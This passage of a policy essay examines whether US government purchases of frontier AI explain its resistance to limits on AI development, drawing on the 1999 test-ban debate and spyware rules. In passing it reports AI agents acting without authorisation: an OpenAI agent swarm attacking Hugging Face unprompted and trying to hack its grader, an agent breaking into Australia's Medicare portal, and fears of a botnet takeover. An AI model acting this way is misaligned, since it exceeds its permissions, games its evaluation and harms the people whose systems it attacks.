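It is harder to tell whether opposition to limits hardened as use grew. American officials' language did become stronger. In September 2025 they told the UN that it would not dictate American AI policy, and a year later they rejected a pause. In November 2026 Trump said of attempts to control or stifle the technology that "we won't allow that to happen", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). By then more than 1.3 million Pentagon employees had tried AI tools.

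But the demands on governments had also grown. The Paris declaration did not restrict training, but by September 2026 more than 20 national leaders wanted binding safety measures and several developers wanted slower progress. A government whose views had not changed would probably have objected more loudly to these larger demands.

But in 2026 the administration also forced two frontier models off the market for a time, set up reviews of new models before release and agreed to an incident channel with China. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described the administration's unpublished framework for AI models as a "de facto" licensing system. If heavier use of AI had turned the government against restrictions in general, it probably would not have adopted more of them as its use grew.

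### When the developers asked to slow down

In September 2026 the government and several of its main suppliers disagreed openly about how fast AI should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

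Amodei proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a lot from studying current models.

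OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. He also wrote that competition between American companies could not justify recklessness, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*, a Greek report that draws on the Washington Post. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX also backed Amodei.

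Altman and Musk expressed agreement, but neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

Trump refused the AI developers' request for regulation within two days. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called their fears "a hoax". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Vance said the request felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

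David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture". The term comes from a theory associated with the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Sacks thought new rules would protect the leading developers from newer rivals. He also suspected that those developers were worried about lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He wrote that a company frightened by its own models could slow down on its own and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

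Sacks had held this view since at least October 2025, when he still worked at the White House. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that he accused Anthropic that month of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". Amodei responded by describing his company's work with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, a month before Amodei's essay.

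The charge has some merit. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to list its shares. Amodei also asked for a limited exemption from antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would also help those companies, as the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam later objected.

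A developer that slows down alone gives its customers a reason to leave, and Anthropic has taken some of that risk. Amodei announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had also paused general releases of new frontier models, and it now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model help develop future ones. Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is significant and would be an odd way to protect a lead, though it may win Anthropic some goodwill. Albergotti (2025) had already judged Amodei's worry to be genuine in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Even if that is right, Amodei may still gain from the rules he proposes.

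Whatever their motives, the suppliers asked the government for slower AI growth and it refused, even though their Pentagon contracts gave them regular access to officials. This counts against the idea that suppliers simply capture the government.

Other suppliers also had access. Nvidia makes chips that developers need for training, and it too has an agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed AI risks as overblown, and Trump made his "hoax" remark in a live phone call to Huang at a conference. The government may have listened to Nvidia rather than the developers. The developers may also have asked for other things in private. By December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) was describing a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

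A government that wanted better models as a customer would also have refused, and so would one worried about China. Suppose three explanations start out equally likely: capture by the developers, the government's own interest as a customer, and rivalry with China. Suppose also that a captured government would have had a 20 per cent chance of refusing, and a government with either of the other motives an 80 per cent chance. The refusal then lowers the probability of capture from 33 to 11 per cent and raises each of the others to 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the last two explanations would stay tied whenever both made refusal equally likely.

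The reasons Trump gave point towards rivalry rather than buying. In the remarks that Garekar and CBS News quote, he spoke about beating China. He did not say that soldiers or civil servants needed the next models, though that would have been a reasonable answer to a supplier proposing to slow down.

### Who speaks for the United States?

None of the main American speakers in Paris, New Delhi or at the UN came from the Pentagon or GSA. Michael Kratsios runs the White House science office, and the Commerce Department official who joined him in New Delhi was there to promote exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led US dealings with China on AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release.

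Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would restrict how armed forces use models but not how capable the models become. It could also interfere with the Pentagon's plan to use AI agents in battle management. Such a concession would be surprising if the military's needs as a customer dominated American diplomacy.

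The concession may be small. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which could leave room for autonomy in minor ones. Defence officials may have asked for that qualification, or Bessent may have been speaking loosely.

A list of speakers is weak evidence about who shaped a position, because departments often comment on a policy before the United States presents it abroad, and the public rarely sees their comments. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements had not revealed who would staff the incident channel with China. The Pentagon could have a large part in it. But the officials known to have led on the subject work on science, finance and trade, so anyone who thinks the buyers were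 in charge needs to provide evidence for it.

### Agencies and countries

If use drives policy, the agencies that rely most on frontier models should oppose limits most strongly. This is hard to check because the government usually presents a single position abroad, whatever its agencies think.

The clearest sign of a conflict between agencies is the Commerce Department's June restriction on Anthropic's two new models. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The NSA had reportedly begun to deploy an earlier Mythos model that spring, so one part of the government was restricting a product line that another part wanted. If the NSA objected, or kept its own access throughout, that would be good evidence of its interest as a customer. The order suggests that such interests were not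 enough to block the restriction.

The comparison between countries also gives little support to the procurement explanation, since Britain has become keener on safeguards while buying more. China's response to Amodei supports a different explanation. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told her that Amodei's proposal was a self-serving attempt to keep a shrinking lead.

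Trump said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, while critics in China thought a slowdown would help the United States. Rivals often think a proposal helps the other side, and they can think so without buying any AI licences.

### The rival explanations

Rivalry with China, unlike procurement, explains why the United States wants to slow another country's AI. A government that only wanted good software would have little reason to hold back foreign developers, whose competition might lower the prices it pays. Yet the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, according to a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said after the meeting that limits on sales of advanced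 chips to China would continue. Washington evidently accepts the idea of slowing AI growth when that growth is in China.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, models such a race between two players. The result depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. There are four possible outcomes:

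- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would rather pause, but each fears being the only one to do so.
- The leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it.

Of the four factors, the winner's advantage reduces the room for an agreement the most. Trump and Bessent treat that advantage as close to unlimited when Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and Bessent says of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Neither player in the model has to be an AI customer, so a government that had never bought a licence could be in the same race.

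But rivalry alone cannot explain why Kratsios saw no reason for any pause, or why Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was bringing "extraordinary prosperity and growth" to people everywhere. Those remarks fit a second explanation, that the government wants AI's economic benefits.

If the government opposes limits to protect investment in AI, it should also defend parts of the industry that matter little to it as a customer. Agencies need a service that works and do not much care how many data centres the country builds, but Trump has complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against both AI and data centres. The sums involved could explain his concern. Reporter.gr puts the combined value of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at nearly $6 trillion, and a slowdown that hurt their share prices would hurt many American investors. By comparison, the Pentagon initially committed about $8 million to its four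 prototype agreements. If this explanation is right, a long fall in AI investment should weaken the government's opposition to limits even if its agencies use the models as much as before.

Trump's hostility to international bodies extends to areas where the government buys nothing. On his first day back in office, he ordered withdrawals from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. This hostility would also explain why he accepts a dialogue with China and a voluntary accord at home but not a role for the UN. It does not explain why in September he rejected the call to slow down, since Amodei's first two steps needed no international body.

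If lobbying were the main cause, the government's position should follow what the companies ask for. It did in June, when the White House shortened its planned review of new models after pushback from the industry, but not in September, when developers asked for a slower pace. Lobbying may work mainly when companies ask for something the president already wants. Or the lobbying that matters may come from investors and chip makers, who have more to lose from a slowdown than from a rule that burdens start-ups. Federal lobbying disclosures could help test these explanations, because companies have to report the issues they lobby on and the agencies they contact, though not what they say.

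These explanations can all be partly true. Rivalry and economic growth seem to explain the most, because Trump and his officials cite them constantly and act on them in ways that procurement would not predict. Hostility to international bodies explains the choice of forum better than it explains the attitude to growth.

### Purchases as reinforcement

The best case for procurement as an explanation is that buying AI may make the American position harder to reverse, even though it did not create that position.

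Buying could shape these positions without anyone mentioning it in a speech. If a president considered limiting AI's growth, the Pentagon's AI project leaders and the civilian agencies that have built work around these products could explain what they would lose. Few officials could have made that case before 2025.

Any effect of purchases on a government's position would be invisible as long as its other reasons for refusing a limit were strong enough on their own. Suppose rivalry, growth and the other reasons add up to 60 points, and purchases add another 10. The purchases change the government's decision only if it rates the danger from AI between 60 and 70. Below that range it would refuse a limit even without them, and above it, it would accept one despite them. The American government is probably nowhere near that range while the president calls the danger a hoax, so its present refusal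 is weak evidence about whether purchases matter.

The weight of 10 could easily be too high. The Pentagon replaced its main classified model in about seven months, and few agencies, if any, have said publicly what they would lose if models stopped improving. Purchases could even make a government less opposed to limits, since one that already has good models installed would lose less in a freeze than one still waiting for them.

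Anthropic's delay of the next Claude is an early test of whether agencies have a large stake in growth. If they are counting on the model, some should complain about the wait, particularly if it continues past January. If they barely notice, their stake is probably small.

The unpublished framework for AI models could be more informative. If it lets agencies use new models while the public waits for a review to finish, the government could slow public releases without slowing its own supply, and would have much less reason, as a customer, to oppose doing so. Internal comments on the UN speeches and the talks with China would be more informative still, if a court or a future administration released them. A Pentagon memo that opposed a limit because a particular mission needed a more capable model would be the strongest evidence so far that buying explains the government's positions.

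Congress may force the administration to explain itself sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a full pause but wants a law to slow self-improving AI by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that would be hard to get at present levels of concern, although four in five Americans want safety rules even if the rules slow development.

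A veto would be useful evidence because the Constitution requires the president to state his objections when he returns a bill to Congress. The procurement explanation would look weaker if Trump cited only China and the economy, and much stronger if the Pentagon lobbied for the veto because it needed AI to improve faster.

An offer from China would test more directly whether rivalry explains these positions. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If Xi proposed a limit that American inspectors could verify and Trump still refused, fear of Chinese cheating would be an unlikely reason. It would then matter which officials had advised him to refuse and what they said they would lose.

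## On what terms could a customer government accept limits?

Two earlier cases give some idea of what a government customer might want in return for accepting a limit on AI. In October 1999, the directors of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories told the Senate how well they could maintain the country's warheads if the government agreed never to test one again. More recently, governments have tried to limit the spyware they buy.

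### The nuclear test ban

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, under a moratorium it could end on its own. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that he would seek a "zero yield" treaty, which would ban nuclear explosions of any size (*Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*). The Independent reported that he had overruled Pentagon advisers who wanted tests with yields of up to 500 tonnes of TNT to ensure the stockpile stayed safe.

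Clinton offered a programme called science-based stockpile stewardship in place of tests. Laboratory staff would inspect ageing warheads for faults and study their materials in experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They would simulate explosions on supercomputers, using data from more than 1,000 earlier tests, and repair or remake parts as needed. Officials would certify the weapons every year. If the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a weapon they considered critical, Clinton was prepared to invoke the treaty's "supreme national interests" clause and resume testing.

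*Statement of Dr. Victor H. Reis* (1999) requested about $4.5 billion for the Energy Department's defence programmes in fiscal year 2000. USIA (1999), the government's information service for foreign audiences, reported that $28 billion had been spent on stewardship since 1992. Some of this would have been spent maintaining warheads even if testing had continued, so the extra cost of a test ban was probably lower.

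The laboratory directors testified on 7 October 1999, less than a week before the Senate voted on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Bruce Tarter of Livermore, in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1999), gave the stewardship programme an "excellent chance" of keeping the weapons safe and reliable but warned that it was "not a sure thing". The new tools had to be ready within about a decade, before many of the scientists with testing experience had left, and each year the programme had received less money than requested.

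In *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship*, Browne (1999) was confident that Los Alamos could maintain the deterrent this way with full support, though budget shortfalls and a growing number of faults reduced his confidence each year. His staff had resolved several problems for which they would once have used a nuclear test. He could not yet say what kind of fault would lead him to recommend a test.

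Paul Robinson of Sandia had the most doubts. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999), he told the senators that nobody could prove stewardship would work and that confidence in the weapons would eventually decline without tests. The directors had called stewardship the best way to maintain the weapons without testing, but he pointed out that they had been told to consider only the case of no testing. Robert Barker, a former weapon designer who had advised three defence secretaries, devoted his testimony, *Statement by Dr. Robert B. Barker* (1999), to the risks of relying on stewardship alone.

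The treaty was soon far short of the votes it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001), and many senators on both sides wanted to delay the vote. Several others refused to delay it. Approval required a two-thirds majority, and on 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against.

A senator who disliked the treaty could quote the directors' doubts, though the directors had not asked for its defeat. After the vote, stewardship continued and the United States went decades without an explosive test. The government could evidently manage without testing, but it refused to promise to do so permanently. This suggests that the loss to the weapons' users was not the only obstacle to the treaty, and perhaps not the main one.

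### Commercial spyware

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell for secretly getting into other people's phones and computers. In March 2023, *Executive Order 14093* (Biden, 2023) barred federal agencies from using any such product that they found to pose a significant security risk to the government or a significant risk of abuse by foreigners. Biden gave a moral reason and also a self-interested one, which was that foreign governments and others had used these tools against American officials.

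Under the order, an agency can use a product only after a senior official certifies that it does not pose these risks. In extraordinary circumstances the official can waive a ban for up to a year if there is no feasible alternative, but has to notify the president within 72 hours. Agencies may still buy spyware for research, testing and cybersecurity. *Spy Games* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, noted that the order did not cover spyware the government makes itself.

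Because agencies make the judgement themselves, a new administration can be more permissive without changing the order. According to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), an NPR report, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon Solutions in 2024. Biden's officials paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order. Trump's officials revived it in August 2025, and a procurement notice shows that the contract was closed out in January 2026. In April 2026 ICE acknowledged for the first time that it used spyware, and claimed to be following Biden's order.

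Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree rules on spyware with other governments. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) sets out the resulting code. Governments that support it intend to assess their suppliers, explore ways to exclude irresponsible ones from public contracts, and have an independent body review their own use of spyware. The code is not binding, and it accepts protecting national security and fighting serious crime as legitimate reasons to use these tools.

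The French Foreign Ministry counted 21 supporting governments at the launch in April 2025. The UK government then added six more, including the United States, which therefore joined under Trump. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, notes that the signatories include countries with serious cases of abuse, such as Poland, Hungary and Greece, and countries that host vendors, such as Italy. Israel and India, which also host vendors, have not joined, and neither has Spain.

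Fewer governments backed the next step, a set of guidelines for the companies that sell hacking tools. Only 14 of the 43 countries at a November 2026 conference endorsed them, Martin (2026) reported in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. The Greek news report *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* (Dnews) lists the United States and Britain among the 14, but not Greece or Hungary. The guidelines carry no penalties, and the French ministry said they do not challenge uses that states consider legitimate for national security.

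Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said there was no clear way to track what governments had done under the code (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wanted governments to attach binding conditions to their purchases. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher in Berlin, doubted that many governments would accept accountability for a capability they consider important to national security. The American signature is therefore weak evidence that Washington would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

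### What carries over to AI

Clinton's decision shows that a president can overrule the users of a technology if he pays for a substitute and keeps the option to withdraw. An AI version of stewardship would be easier in one respect, because a model's stored parameters stay the same, while warheads contain materials that decay in ways scientists don't fully understand. An agency could keep a fixed model running for years, although the model's knowledge would go out of date and attackers would find new ways to fool it.

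Stewardship, however, was designed for a customer who wanted existing weapons to keep working. Robinson told the Senate that a ban would in effect freeze the designs of the nuclear parts of warheads. A promise to maintain current AI models would do little to reassure a government that wants AI for tasks those models can't do. The US government also had seven years' experience without nuclear tests by the time of the vote, whereas no agency has yet tried working for even one year with a deliberately frozen model.

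The spyware case is less useful, because buyers' rules affect which companies get government business, not how capable the software becomes. Such rules can matter a good deal when governments are a vendor's main customers, but frontier developers earn far more from other customers, so a purchasing rule alone could not slow their research. The case does suggest a motive for limits, which is that governments can be harmed by a technology they also buy, as Australia was when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal.

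### Keeping and repairing existing models

An AI limit could at least let customers keep using every model already in service. They would also need those models repaired, because a model with a known security fault may be worse than no model. But developers often create new versions by training an old model further, so a broad right to repair could let them keep improving models despite the limit.

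Similarly, the United States converted a set of B61-7 gravity bombs into ground-penetrating B61-11s without a nuclear test. Robinson used this example to show that a test ban would not stop the country from adapting proven designs to new uses.

Negotiators could cap the computing used to repair a model at, say, 1 per cent of the computing used to train it. A model trained with 10^26 operations could then receive another 10^24. This cap might not be strict enough on its own, because a small amount of well-chosen training can sometimes add a lot of ability. Outside testers would also have to check that the repaired model had not become much better at dangerous tasks such as hacking.

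Agencies could still get more from a fixed model by connecting it to better software, as the anonymous critic of GenAI.mil wanted. This would make a limit easier for customers to accept. But a model with more tools can also do more damage, so negotiators would have to decide whether to restrict the tools too.

### Guaranteed supply

A right to use old models is worth little if the developer stops offering them. An agreement could require developers to keep existing models on sale at a capped price, and to deposit a copy of each with a trustee so that someone else could run it if the company failed. The deposited copies would attract thieves, so they would need strong protection.

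Governments would have to pay for some of this. One per cent of the Energy Department's 1999 budget request would be $45 million a year, more than five times what the Pentagon obligated when it signed its four prototype agreements with frontier developers. That amount probably would not fund a full maintenance programme, but it could keep a few models available for the most important work.

A foreign customer would need a guarantee of continued access from the US government as well as the developer. The export restriction of June 2026 cut off two Anthropic models worldwide, and no contract with Anthropic could have prevented it. The United States could promise its allies continued access to existing models in return for supporting a limit. Britain or Australia might well value that promise more than a better model that the US government could take away.

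### Checking that rivals comply

Better verification has changed the Senate's mind before. In the 1980s Robinson led American negotiations on two treaties that restricted the size of nuclear explosions. The treaties had gone unratified for years because of doubts about verification. After the negotiators added on-site inspections and technical monitoring, the Senate approved both unanimously, and they entered into force in December 1990. The end of the Cold War must have helped too.

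The zero-yield ban was harder to check. Robinson called strict compliance unverifiable, and Clinton had admitted that American monitors could not detect very small explosions with high confidence. A government may still accept a limit if the violations it cannot detect bring little military benefit. Negotiators of an AI limit would have a similar reason to prefer a cap on the largest training runs over a ban on all improvement, because those runs need large data centres that inspectors could visit, while a handful of researchers can find a better training method in an ordinary office.

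However, better methods would gradually weaken the cap. If they halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could do with 10^26 operations what had previously taken 8 × 10^26. Negotiators would have to lower the cap regularly or accept some growth in ability. If inspectors could count chips but not see new methods, it would be hard for a government to be nearly certain that a rival was complying, as the earlier worked example required.

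A right to withdraw would make it easier for a government to tolerate some doubt. Officials could certify each year that they could still do essential work with the permitted models and that they had found no serious cheating. They should decide beforehand what would justify withdrawal, a question Browne could not yet answer about nuclear tests. They would also need a notice period, since a developer with idle chips could restart training within days. The test-ban treaty requires six months' notice.

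### Exemptions for national security

Governments often prefer to exempt their security agencies from the start. In the AI Act of 2024, European lawmakers excluded systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States signed under Biden in September 2024, does not cover national defence. It also lets states leave out activities that protect their national security, if they comply with international law.

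Neither text limits training, so the exemptions mainly reduce protection for people affected by the excluded uses. That can be a serious loss, but the rest of the law still works. An exemption from a training limit, however, could defeat the limit's purpose. If a law capped training at 10^26 operations but exempted work for an army, a developer with a defence contract could use ten times that much. The resulting model would be as dangerous as a civilian one if it escaped control, and the developer could later apply what it had learned to commercial products.

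Inspectors could not enter the data centres that worried rivals most, so rivals would have to assume the worst about one another's exempt projects. Each side would then have a strong reason to use its own exemption in full.

The exemption would also give governments a much larger stake in growth. If developers could train larger models only for defence, the Pentagon would be the sole customer for each new model and would have to pay most of the cost, which other customers now cover. Developers would then depend on the Pentagon's next order, much as aerospace companies did in James Kurth's account of the Cold War. A limit with this exemption could therefore make government and supplier depend on each other, which they mostly don't in frontier AI today.

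Exempting secret uses would be safer than exempting secret training. Inspectors could count chips and measure how much computing a data centre uses without learning what an intelligence agency asks its models. If governments insisted on an exemption for training too, Biden's spyware waiver would be a better pattern than a blanket exclusion, because it expires after a year and a named official has to justify it. But other countries would also have to be told about any waiver, since one reported only to the president would not reassure them.

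### What contracts could say now

Agencies could make themselves less dependent on AI growth without a treaty. They could begin by replacing clauses that require the latest model, such as those that would follow from the Pentagon's model parity rule, with performance requirements. For example, an office that sorts intelligence reports could require 97 per cent accuracy on 2,000 of its own past reports, with a cap on serious errors. A supplier could meet that requirement with a two-year-old model. If no supplier could meet it, the office would have a record of work for which it needed a better model.

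Fixed requirements have drawbacks. Suppliers can tune a model to a test, so the office would have to keep changing the questions. In cyber defence, the standard a model must meet also depends on what attackers can do. A model that was good enough in January may not be by June. Agencies could set requirements relative to current threats for that kind of work and use fixed ones for tax forms and meeting notes.

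Contracts could also require the supplier to keep the previous approved model available as a fallback for perhaps two years. The agency would switch to it for a day every few months to check that its work could continue. The Pentagon would probably resist at first because of its parity rule, but if a new model failed, it would be better off with an old one than with none.

The contract should also specify what happens if a supplier pauses. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next training run makes this a practical matter. During a pause, the supplier could keep existing models running at the agreed price, continue to fix security faults, and say when it expects to resume. The agency would agree not to count the pause against the company in the next competition. An outside evaluator could confirm the safety reason, to stop companies from passing off ordinary delays as caution.

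Using several suppliers would not protect an agency from a limit on growth. If each of four suppliers had an independent 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing all four would be 0.01 per cent, but a limit would apply to all four on the same day. Having several suppliers could even make an agency want more growth, because staff who can always switch to the current leader get used to frequent improvements. Tillipman's remedies for lock-in, such as prices agreed in advance, would not help with a halt across the industry either, because they protect a customer only from its own supplier.

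### Would a government plan for limits it opposes?

One objection is that no government will prepare for a limit it does not want. Trump has promised not to let anyone stifle AI, and an official who drafted plans for a freeze might seem disloyal. Such plans could also weaken the American bargaining position, since a rival that learned of them might conclude that Washington was ready to concede. The history of the test ban partly supports the objection. Clinton ordered the stewardship programme almost two years before he chose a zero-yield treaty, but he already wanted a ban.

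The objection is much stronger against treaty terms than against contract clauses. An agency can want a fallback because models fail or courts intervene, and terms for a pause because suppliers have begun to pause. The Pentagon spent seven months replacing Claude without a plan, so even an official who strongly opposes limits on AI could want the next replacement to go faster.

Planning could also strengthen the case against limits. The laboratory directors' testimony was useful to opponents because the directors had studied what could go wrong. If agencies tried working with frozen models and found that important tasks suffered, a government opposed to limits would have better evidence than it has now. Without such trials, it can claim that its agencies need growth, but it can't say how much.

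Britain may be a more likely place to start, since Prime Minister Burnham already wants international guardrails. A ministry could have one team use the same model for a year while another team doing similar work received every update, then compare the teams' errors and hours worked.
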